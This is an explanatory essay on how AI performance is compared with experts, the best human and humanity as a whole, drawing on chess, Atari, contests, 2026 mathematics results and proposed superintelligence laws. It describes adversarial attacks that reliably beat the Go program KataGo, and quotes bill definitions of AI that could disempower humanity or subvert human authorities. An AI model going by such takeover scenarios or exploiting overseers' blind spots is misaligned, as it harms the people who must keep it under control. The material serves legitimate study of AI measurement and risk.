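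*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports that three leading developers had published before the standard existed. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources and found that Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the rest. Readers of Google's report could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level on questions relevant to biological weapons.

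The repaired comparison was still flawed, because Gemini had to pick one correct answer on the virology test, while the experts had to find every true statement. Gemini's easier format can hide real progress. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on it, but on the harder format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. We therefore can't tell from Gemini's score on the easier format whether it knew more than the virologists.

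## Better than the best human

In its plain sense, "superhuman" means beyond what any human can do, so a program is superhuman at a task only if it outperforms the best living person. Reading X-rays better than the median radiologist isn't enough, because the best radiologists may still read them better than the program does.

The best human is also easier to define than an expert, because nobody has to decide who counts as an expert. The best reader of X-rays is the same person whether we compare radiologists, doctors or all adults. Once a program reads X-rays more accurately than she does, a hospital can't get a more accurate reading from any one person working alone.

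In competitive games, the players have already worked out who is best, so a long enough match against the champion will show whether a program is better.

### Chess

Chess ratings predict what share of the points a player will take from an opponent, with a win worth one point and a draw worth half. If a player's rating is *d* higher than her opponent's, her expected share is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). This is 64% for a rating lead of 100 and 91% for a lead of 400.

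Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, but six games are too few to prove much. If two players are equal and half their games are draws, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Estimates put Deep Blue's rating at about 2850. Magnus Carlsen, for many years the highest-rated human, is rated about 2840, so a match between them would be close.

The strongest programs now have ratings of about 3700, roughly 860 points above Carlsen's. If the formula holds over such a large gap, Carlsen could expect to score 0.7 points in a hundred games against one of them, which means a draw or two and no wins. The gap is approximate because program ratings come mostly from games between programs, but no plausible correction would close it. Chess programs are therefore superhuman whether they are compared with a typical person, an expert or the best human.

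### Finding the best human

Most tasks, such as summarising contracts or diagnosing rare diseases, have no world champion, so researchers test a sample of people and use the top score. That score depends heavily on how many people they test. The table shows the average top score for random samples of different sizes, assuming that ability follows a normal distribution (the bell curve).

| People tested | Average top score, in standard deviations above the mean | The same score on a test with mean 100 and standard deviation 15 |
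|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 138 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 158 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 173 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 196 |

Suppose an AI scores 145 on this test. It has an 87% chance of beating everyone in a random sample of 100 people, yet about 11 million living people would score higher. Beating the best of 100 volunteers is therefore weak evidence that an AI would beat the best person alive.

The top score also varies widely from one sample to the next. With 100 people, it falls between 128 and 149 nine times out of ten. This range assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and researchers rarely know whether the highest scores do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the DeepMind paper, says that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Researchers often estimate a margin of error by drawing new samples, with repeats, from the people they have tested and seeing how much the result changes.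 That works well for an average but not for a maximum, because no new sample can contain a score above the highest in the original. With 100 people, 63% of the new samples will have the same top score as the original.

Practice makes it even harder to estimate the best human performance from a random sample of adults, because the best person at a task has usually spent years on it and the sample may contain nobody who has. World records avoid this difficulty because the people who set them have practised and competed to do so.

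World records in Atari games are often far above the beginner's score usually used as the human baseline. On the usual scale, based on that score, the median world record was about 4,400%, and the mean was 99,300% because a few records were thousands of times the baseline. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* also scored the Rainbow program on a new scale, with the world record at 100%. Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two of 58 games.

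Time limits explained very little of the gap between the programs and the human records, although they did give the records an unfair advantage. People had set the records over several hours of play, while researchers usually stopped the programs after 30 minutes, or even five. In an easy game such as *Atlantis*, a good program never dies, so its score mostly depends on how long it may play. Marin Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow under stricter rules, which included repeating some of its moves at random so that it couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence. It scored a median of 2.6% and beat one record with a 30-minute limit, and scored 2.8% and beat three with no limit.

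Those results date from 2019, and later programs did much better. In 2023 Jiajun Fan and colleagues reported one that had beaten 24 of the world records. But if few people have competed for a record, a good player may be able to break it quickly, and three of the Atari games had no record at all. Records can also be wrong. In 2018 Twin Galaxies, the organisation whose records Toromanoff and colleagues used, deleted a 35-year-old time for the racing game *Dragster* after players showed that the time was impossible to achieve in the game.

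### Programs that lose to unusual play

A program that beats a champion in normal play may still lose to someone who has studied its weaknesses. The forum post *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"* gives the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. It says AlphaStar beat Serral, then the top human player, but people could reliably beat it with tactics designed for use against programs. Someone replying imagined a program that wins 95% of its games when the best human wins 90%. Many people would call it superhuman, but if opponents can steer play into the situations where it loses, they can make it lose far more than 5% of the time.

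Go provides the clearest evidence that a program can be stronger than the best human and still have weaknesses that people can exploit. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Go programs soon became much stronger than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported a way to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs. Their attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played ordinary Go badly enough to lose to an amateur. People could learn to play the same way. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

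Defences have had limited success. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three: training KataGo on positions like those that had fooled it, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different neural network design. Some protected against known attacks, but new attackers still beat all three, winning 91%, 81% and 78% of their games.

KataGo was better than the best human in normal play but worse than a well-prepared amateur in the games where it did worst. A single rating can't show both. The reply to the forum post suggests reporting two results: the highest-ranked person whom the program beats more than 40% of the time, and the lowest-ranked person who beats it more than 60% of the time. For KataGo, these would be a world champion and a strong amateur. For a top chess program, there may be nobody who meets the second condition.

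The worst-case comparison is somewhat unfair to programs. Attackers can play an unchanging copy of KataGo millions of times to find a weakness, which nobody can do with a human champion. A champion who lost twice to the same trick would also start preparing for it. We therefore don't know how well people would do if attackers could study them as thoroughly. Worst-case results still matter for a program that filters fraudulent payments, because fraudsters can choose which payments to submit. Average results matter more for weather forecasting, where no opponent chooses the inputs.

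### From one game to nearly every task

Definitions of superintelligence extend the comparison from one task to nearly all mental work. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good described a machine that would far outdo "any man however clever" at every kind of intellectual work. This definition compares the machine with one person at a time, but the standard is still very high because the machine has to beat the best person in each field.

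Good argued that such a machine could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity and the machine surpasses any person at all of those. Each generation of machines would then build a more capable one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". But large organisations design today's computers and AI systems, and a machine could be a better designer than any one engineer without being better than a company that employs thousands of them. Good's argument therefore needs another premise, such as that the machine is so much better than each engineer that it also outperforms the company.

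*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known modern definition of superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. "Humans" could mean individuals or humanity as a whole. Bostrom seems to mean individuals, because elsewhere in the book he compares superintelligence with the best current human minds. He also discusses "collective superintelligence", made up of many smaller minds working together, but this term refers to the makeup of the superintelligence and doesn't change which humans it is compared with.

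These definitions have since become part of a political argument. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 70,000 people have signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the technology has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable.

Legislators have also proposed definitions. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal included one in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill that would make developers submit their largest models for government testing. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises a bill that Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026, which would ban superintelligence outright, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced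 the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* in the same month. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which would make developing superintelligence a crime.

| Text | Operative words | Who the AI is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | Probably each person singly, though the words allow either reading |
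| U.S. Senate (Hawley and Blumenthal) | "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks" | Not stated |
| Sanders and Casar, performance test | "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" | Not stated |
| Sanders and Casar, danger test | "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | All people together |
| ControlAI | "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" | Organised groups of people in one country |

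The two American bills require only that a system match humans, and neither defines which humans. If "human" means a typical person, the bills might already ban products on sale today, since leading models beat typical people on the ARC puzzles and do well against professionals on office tasks. If it means the best human in each field, a developer could argue that the bills cover no existing system.

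This matters less in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, because a superintelligence must also be able to work independently for long periods and to change itself in ways that could escape human control. In the summary of the Sanders and Casar bill, a system only has to pass the performance test across "a broad range" of tasks.

News coverage made the test sound stricter. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a ban on systems that exceed human cognition. Neither mentioned that a system could meet the test just by matching human cognition.

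The danger test and the British bill take a different approach, defining superintelligence by what it could do to people. The bill's "relevant human authorities" are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. All of them pool knowledge, divide up work and use tools, so the AI is compared with people acting together, though not with humanity as a whole. The bill's definition also concerns power more than intelligence. It would exclude an AI that was better than every living mathematician but couldn't threaten the country's security, and include a less intelligent system that could disable the police and the army.

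The British bill is unlikely to become law, because bills from individual MPs rarely do (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*) and the government won't support this one (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). A minister, Baroness Lloyd, had already told the House of Lords in January that the definition of superintelligence was still under debate (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Some speakers use the word with no comparison in mind. President Trump said in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call.

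### The case against human baselines

Some researchers think human performance is the wrong target altogether. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use Carlsen as their example. He may be the greatest human chess player ever, but it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, which didn't include chess. The level of the best human is therefore an accident of biology, and researchers have no particular reason to aim for it.

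Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that human baselines are "ultimately orthogonal to the route to superhuman capability". Programs can improve by playing against themselves or exploring simulated worlds, without imitating people. A fixed list of human skills also leaves out useful tasks no human can do. They would instead measure how quickly a system learns new skills. Their proposed goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can learn to outperform humans at anything humans can do and also learn useful tasks humans can't do.

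This argument depends partly on a disputed claim that human intelligence isn't general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that a brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both claims could be true, since one is about an ideal learner and the other is about actual people.

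Chess supports the argument about measurement, which doesn't depend on that dispute. Chess programs' ratings rose from about 2850 to 3700 while developers measured progress mainly in games between programs. Carlsen's rating stopped mattering long ago to anyone trying to build a stronger program. Most tasks don't have such a convenient measure, though. For example, we can't find out which of two programs gives better legal advice by having them play each other.

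Measuring how fast a system learns also requires a standard for how well it must learn. Someone who claims that a system learned contract law in a day still has to say how well it learned it. In their own definition, Goldfeder and colleagues require the system to "exceed humans", which brings back the human baseline without specifying which humans. They accept that human performance can be a useful reference point early in development. They also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, so two laboratories could test learning speed on quite different tasks and both claim to be ahead.

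Another reason to keep human baselines is that safety rules have a different purpose from research goals. A government wants to know whether people could detect and stop a dangerous system, and it can't tell that from the system's rating against other programs or from how fast the system learns. The British bill mentions the army and the police because they are among the people who would have to respond.

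Some safety thresholds can be applied without measuring human performance. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill requires testing for any system trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The British bill would restrict the development of certain "precursor" skills, including the ability to break into computer networks independently, which testers could check for directly. But the amount of computation is only a rough sign of danger. If developers learn to produce the same abilities with a tenth of the computation, a dangerous system could fall below the threshold. To set the threshold correctly, regulators would need to know what systems trained with a given amount of computation can do against human defenders.

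The people an AI is up against aren't necessarily the best in the world. An AI that is a worse hacker than the best human could still break into a hospital whose IT staff are overworked. A bank with a large security team could still stop an AI that is better than any individual security expert, because the team can share what it notices and keep watch around the clock.

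## Better than humanity as a whole

People have rarely solved hard problems alone. Even Andrew Wiles, who worked on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, relied on other mathematicians. His plan depended on a conjecture that two Japanese mathematicians had developed in the 1950s, and on work in the 1980s by Gerhard Frey and Ken Ribet, who linked that conjecture to Fermat's theorem. After Wiles announced his proof in 1993, a colleague checking it found a gap, and Wiles needed the help of a former student, Richard Taylor, to close it.

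The best argument for comparing AI with humanity as a whole is that people's achievements depend on other people's work. A mathematician with no books, colleagues or predecessors would prove very little, so an AI that outperforms her may still be far behind what people can do together. An AI model has also learned from the writing of millions of people before anyone tests it, so it seems unfair to compare it with people who can't draw on that writing too. And a claim that AI can discover things people couldn't have discovered is about all people, including those who weren't tested.

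The standard is too demanding for most everyday decisions. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays can't hire humanity instead.

### Four readings of the phrase

"Humanity as a whole" can mean several things, and an AI may beat humanity in one sense but not in another.

| Reading | What counts as the human result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Everything that at least one person can do | All the problems that any team in a contest solves |
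| Pooled judgement | One answer formed from many people's answers | The market price of a company's shares |
| Organised institution | What people produce when they divide up the work and coordinate | A new airliner |
| Civilisation | What people can do with stored knowledge and decades of time | The whole of mathematics |

The four readings can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. An institution can do things that coverage leaves out, as when a manufacturer builds an airliner that none of its employees could build alone. But institutions also fail at some things that coverage includes. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an essay on a website about mathematics and AI safety, notes that a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive or abandons a bad policy. Many investors had known about the mistake for years, but the company kept making it.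 An AI that runs a business better than the company does may therefore still do worse than the company would have done by following the best advice it ignored.

Each of these readings must also specify which tools people may use. If people can use the AI they are being compared with, they can always match it by copying its answers. Epoch AI's FrontierMath contest avoided this by allowing the internet but banning AI tools. That rule is easy to enforce in a contest lasting an afternoon, but much harder to apply to humanity as a whole now that many mathematicians use AI in their daily work.

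### When human advice stops helping

Humanity can't take a test as a group, but we can compare an AI with it indirectly by checking whether people can improve the AI's answers. If they can, somebody knows something useful that the AI doesn't. If no advice from anyone helps, the AI already has everything that people could contribute to the task.

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* makes this one level of a longer scale, illustrated mostly with chess.

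| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that its operators can't | Chess programs in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | The AI is weaker overall but makes some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | The AI wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | The AI performs as well as exceptionally good people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
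| Superhuman | The AI always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing | Chess programs in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | The AI is far above the human level, or wins in ways that people don't understand | Computer arithmetic |
| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Checkers programs in 2007 |

The scale describes an AI's ability relative to the people who build or operate it, so the comparison group can change from one row to the next. For example, the "par-human" program played a strong amateur and would have lost to the masters in the rows above.

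The levels don't always come in this order. Most people can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a program that plays it optimally isn't superhuman. An AI can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient if it plays brilliantly most of the time but sometimes makes a mistake that a human expert can see. KataGo, a Go program that lost to a well-prepared amateur, is an example.

Arbital defines two kinds of efficiency. An AI's estimates are efficient relative to a group of people if nobody in the group can predict which way they will be wrong. A superintelligent AI might not know how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star, but we shouldn't be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. If we could, the AI could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate. An AI's choices are efficient if, for its chosen plan *x* and every plan *y* that people can devise,

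U(*x*) ≥ U(*y*),

where U is the expected value of a plan by the AI's own goals. Because the people may belong to an institution and use its plans, this is a stricter test than beating each of them separately.

Share prices are the nearest familiar example of efficient estimates. Investors can be badly wrong about a company, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change in a large company's share price over the next month. The market's pooled judgement is therefore close to efficient relative to individual investors. But the market produces only prices, and nobody knows how to use a market to design a nuclear power station that we could be confident no engineer could improve.

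People can show that an AI isn't efficient with a single useful suggestion, so failing to find one doesn't prove that it is. The evidence for efficiency is only as good as the effort people have put into finding improvements. Passing the threshold may also make little practical difference. In a comment on Arbital's essay, a reader argues that an AI's economic value doesn't jump when it becomes better than people in every way instead of most ways, since an AI that benefits from a human hint once a year is worth nearly as much as one that never does.

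### The decline of human-computer chess teams

In chess, people have tried to improve on programs for decades. Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer, and organisers later held "freestyle" tournaments open to any mixture of people and programs. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one of these tournaments using three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were good at deciding which positions to investigate and which program to trust. At that time a program could beat nearly any human and still benefit from human help.

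Arbital suggests that this had changed by about 2016, when human-computer teams were starting to lose to programs playing alone. Its evidence is thin, since it gives no tournament results, includes a request for a citation, and relies mainly on the impression that advanced chess had dropped out of the news. Tournaments might disappear because human help no longer improves play, but they might also disappear because they lose their sponsors.

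Results from shortly before that date weakly suggest the opposite. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that at a 2014 freestyle tournament, teams that included humans won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. Those totals don't show which did better unless we also know how many games each played and how good their computers were.

Correspondence chess provides more recent evidence, because its main international federation lets players use programs and take days over a move. Nearly all top-level games are now draws. This could mean that players do not regularly find better moves than the programs, but it could also happen if they did. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, and if so, slightly better moves would not be enough to beat a strong opponent.

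If teams of humans and programs stopped beating programs alone, that also wouldn't prove that human advice is worthless. Suppose a grandmaster disagrees with the program 100 times and is right ten times. If each good suggestion gains as much as each bad one loses, a team that always follows her will do worse than the program alone. She still sees something the program misses on ten occasions, but the team can't tell which ten. To show that a program is efficient, we would have to show that no such good suggestions exist, and a tournament between teams and programs can't establish that.

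Arbital's essays differ slightly on how strong chess programs have become. *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* says that unaided people can no longer detect any systematic flaw in how a 2015 program pursues a win. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* more cautiously treats a modern program as efficient relative to an ordinary person, but allows that a grandmaster with hours to think might find a better move. Programs have become much stronger since then, so chess is still a plausible example of efficiency, but the tournament evidence doesn't settle whether it is one.

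### Contests with many people

Contests can directly measure how many problems a group of people solves collectively. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath contest, the eight human teams together solved eight of the 23 problems, or 35%, while o4-mini solved five.

Combining the teams' results gives the humans several attempts at each problem, but it also makes up for gaps in each team's expertise. The contest's harder problems came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch AI acknowledges that no team had specialists in all four. When the results are combined, a topologist on one team can fill a gap on another. The combined figure of 35% doesn't show how much of the increase came from this wider expertise and how much came from extra attempts at problems that several teams already knew enough to solve.

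The choice of problems and the time limit also affected the result. Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning, so it picked problems that needed little background knowledge or suited the participants' specialities. It thought AI was very likely already ahead of people on the full FrontierMath set if knowledge counted too. But people might have done much better with more than one afternoon. o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes on a problem, while participants who answered a survey spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

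AI scores have since risen far above 35%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the corrected FrontierMath, compared with 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that tier has 43 problems, two of them public, so 97.6% is equivalent to solving 40 of the 41 private ones. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. On the original version of the same tier, GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 31%, and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%.

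OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which could give its models an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found no sign of such an advantage in that model's results. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the hardest problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, though the difference could be due to chance.

Even a perfect score on FrontierMath wouldn't show that an AI is better than humanity as a whole. Fifteen of the contest problems were too hard for all forty participants, but mathematicians had written those problems and worked out the answers. Humanity would therefore score close to 100% on a test like this, apart from the mistakes in the answer key. A high score can show that an AI is faster than people, or that it knows more than any one of them, but matching answers that people already have doesn't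 take it beyond human knowledge.

The same is true of programming contests, although AI systems have now solved problems that every human contestant missed. At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), 139 university teams of three had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best human team solved 11, and none solved Problem C, which asks how to open a network of ducts so that liquid fills a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible.

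Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved Problem C within half an hour. The ducts that fill the reservoirs can be partly open, so there are infinitely many settings to consider. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority, calculated the best flow for those priorities, and then searched for the priorities that made the filling slowest. The minimax theorem guarantees that this worst case gives the answer to the original problem.

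Gemini solved ten problems, which would have put it second among the teams. Human contestants had solved both of the problems it missed. It therefore solved fewer problems than the contestants did collectively, even though it solved one that none of them had, much like the invented AI that solved question 10 but only five questions overall.

An OpenAI system did better, solving all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Together, about 400 students solved fewer. Willison (2025) adds that GPT-5 solved 11 and an experimental model solved the last, and that the system could run code but had no internet access.

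The ICPC has scheduled its 2026 finals for April 2027, so there is no result from them yet. But two other programming contests took place in 2026. One of them, the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, had only 12 human finalists in its algorithm division, all among the best programmers in the world. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the finalists solved.

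OpenAI also won AtCoder's other division, in which contestants try to get the best possible result on an open-ended task. Przemysław Dębiak, who had narrowly beaten an OpenAI model there in 2025, guessed that humans would need at least a few more days to match the AI's score. If he is right, the AI beat the finalists under the time limit, but they could have matched its score with enough time.

At the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, an AI system scored 535.4 out of 600 and the best student scored 498.27. The system worked under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026). It beat the best student, but not necessarily the students' combined results. If different students did best on different problems, the highest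 student scores on each problem could add up to more than 535.4.

In all these contests, people competed separately and had only a few hours. The AtCoder finalists couldn't pool their ideas on the two problems they missed, and nobody could ask a specialist. The organisers also normally have solutions before a contest begins. The results are strong evidence that AI can outperform everyone present, but to compare it with humanity as a whole, we need problems whose answers nobody knows.

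### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2026 AI solved several such problems, including four that mathematicians and computer scientists considered especially important.

| Problem | Open since | Result | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | False | An OpenAI model |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | True | OpenAI models |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 1969 | 9/4 | OpenAI models |
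| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | True | Levent Alpöge and Claude |

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's guess about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, many mathematicians considered this the most significant AI result in their field up to that point.

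The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

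The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how quickly the work grows as computers multiply larger grids of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ steps for grids of size *n*, and decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*, reports that OpenAI's proof gives the exact value as 2.25. The AI therefore went beyond what humanity had achieved. Because many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, it also corrected what was probably the experts' pooled judgement.

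The Riemann hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years, as Yates (2026) writes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. On 20 November Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

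These are the best evidence so far that AI can surpass humanity as a whole at something. The human side included generations of specialists who had libraries, colleagues and each other's partial results. The Riemann hypothesis also carried a $1 million prize. No contest could give people such generous conditions, so it would be hard to argue that they lost only because they ran out of time.

### How much the solutions prove

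Comparing AI with humanity only on unsolved problems gives AI an advantage. If we test two students using only questions that one of them got wrong, the other will win by getting a single question right. Humanity scores zero on any list of open problems because the list leaves out everything people have solved. An AI that solves one of these problems has done something no person had done, but it may still be unable to do many things that people can.

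To compare overall ability in mathematics, we would also need to know how many past human discoveries an AI could make for itself. We can't easily test this with current models, because their training data includes those discoveries. Researchers could instead train a model only on mathematics published before, say, 1990, then ask it to prove theorems that people discovered later.

The famous solutions are also selected from an unknown number of attempts. If a company tries a model on 600 open problems and the model solves 3% of them, the company can announce 18 discoveries without mentioning the 582 failures. Much of the most impressive work has come from AI companies, which have disclosed little about which problems they tried or how much they spent.

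Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that counts failures as well as successes. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a list of 1,217 problems that Erdős posed, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. He chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. Epoch AI gave five leading models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five.

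The test may understate the model's ability, because an answer counted only if the model also wrote a proof that a computer could check. Writing such a proof can take much more work than finding the idea. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the computer-checkable version was 1.2 million lines.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), each in less than a day. Nobody had solved any of them in the decades since Erdős posed them. But this result is weak evidence that AI can now solve whatever people can't. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say that the earlier solutions "fall short of a systematic study" of what AI can do, and they found in their own study that AI still couldn't solve most of the problems they chose.

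It is also hard to know how much effort people had put into a problem before an AI solved it. Many of Erdős's problems attracted little attention and turned out to be fairly easy once someone tried. A problem can stay open for 50 years because hundreds of specialists have failed to solve it, or because only a few people ever looked at it. The four problems in the table clearly stayed open because many specialists failed, so they are better evidence than a long list of obscure ones.

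Another objection is that AI systems draw on human mathematics, and they certainly do. The computer-checkable version of the unit distance proof was so long mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite. But mathematicians had the same theorem available and hadn't used it to solve the problem. AI's use of human work is a good objection to the claim that AI could have produced all that mathematics without us, but not to the much smaller claim that it got further than people from the same starting point.

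An AI can outperform people by using what they already know. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one FrontierMath problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that made much of the intended work unnecessary. Humanity had this knowledge in the sense that someone had written it down, but the problem's author didn't know the preprint existed. An AI that has read most of the literature could therefore do better than people in practice without knowing anything new.

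AI's share of the credit for proving the Riemann hypothesis is less clear. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting and then moving to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore shows that one mathematician working with an AI could do what the rest of humanity hadn't, but not that Claude could have done it alone. If Alpöge's guidance was necessary, Claude wasn't efficient at this task.

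The same uncertainty affects other recent results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* list of open problems originally credited each solution to either humans or AI. In September 2026 Epoch AI added the label "human + AI", because people had solved several problems by actively directing an AI and probably wouldn't have solved them without it. One researcher said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions to a joint solution. Another said the human collaborators had used their mathematical judgement to make some of the most important decisions. So in mathematics, unlike chess, there is some recent evidence that human advice still helps, at least when it comes from a skilled mathematician.

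All these results come from mathematics and closely related parts of computer science, where a model can try thousands of ideas on a computer and a program can reject the wrong ones. If an AI proposes a cancer drug, however, laboratories have to make it, hospitals have to recruit patients and doctors have to follow them for years. Even if the AI had better ideas than every researcher, it would still need much of the organised effort that makes humanity as a whole so capable.

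Humanity also gets better when it learns from AI. A week after the unit distance result, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. People had also shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently reduced that bound to 240. GPT-6 Astra then helped reduce it to 186. Anyone trying to improve on 186 can now start from the published proof, so a comparison between AI and humanity has to specify a cutoff date for human knowledge.

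## How far groups outperform their best members

An AI that beats the best human has almost beaten humanity as a whole if groups do little better than their best members, but AI could need years more to pass humanity if groups do much better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital essay *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives an example of a task where a group does little better than its best member and one where it does much better. He imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. Its strongest player probably couldn't beat the world champion, even with help from thousands of colleagues. But Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Much of the disagreement about how far groups outperform their best members is about how many important tasks are like Go and how many are like designing an airliner.

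### What the arithmetic predicts

Suppose *k* people try a problem, and each independently has a probability *p* of solving it. They all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Each person's chance | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

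A group can outperform its best member even if nobody in it is outstanding. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of answering any question correctly on a 100-question test, the best of them will typically score about 15, but at least one of them will have the right answer to about 65 of the questions.

The formula assumes that each person's chance of failing a question doesn't depend on whether others fail it. In practice, some problems are hard for everyone. Suppose half the questions are beyond all ten people, and each person has a 20% chance on each of the rest. The average score is still 10, but the group covers only 45 questions, and a million such people couldn't cover more than 50. In the FrontierMath contest, eight teams averaging 19% together covered 35% of the problems, compared with the 81% they would have covered if their successes had been independent.

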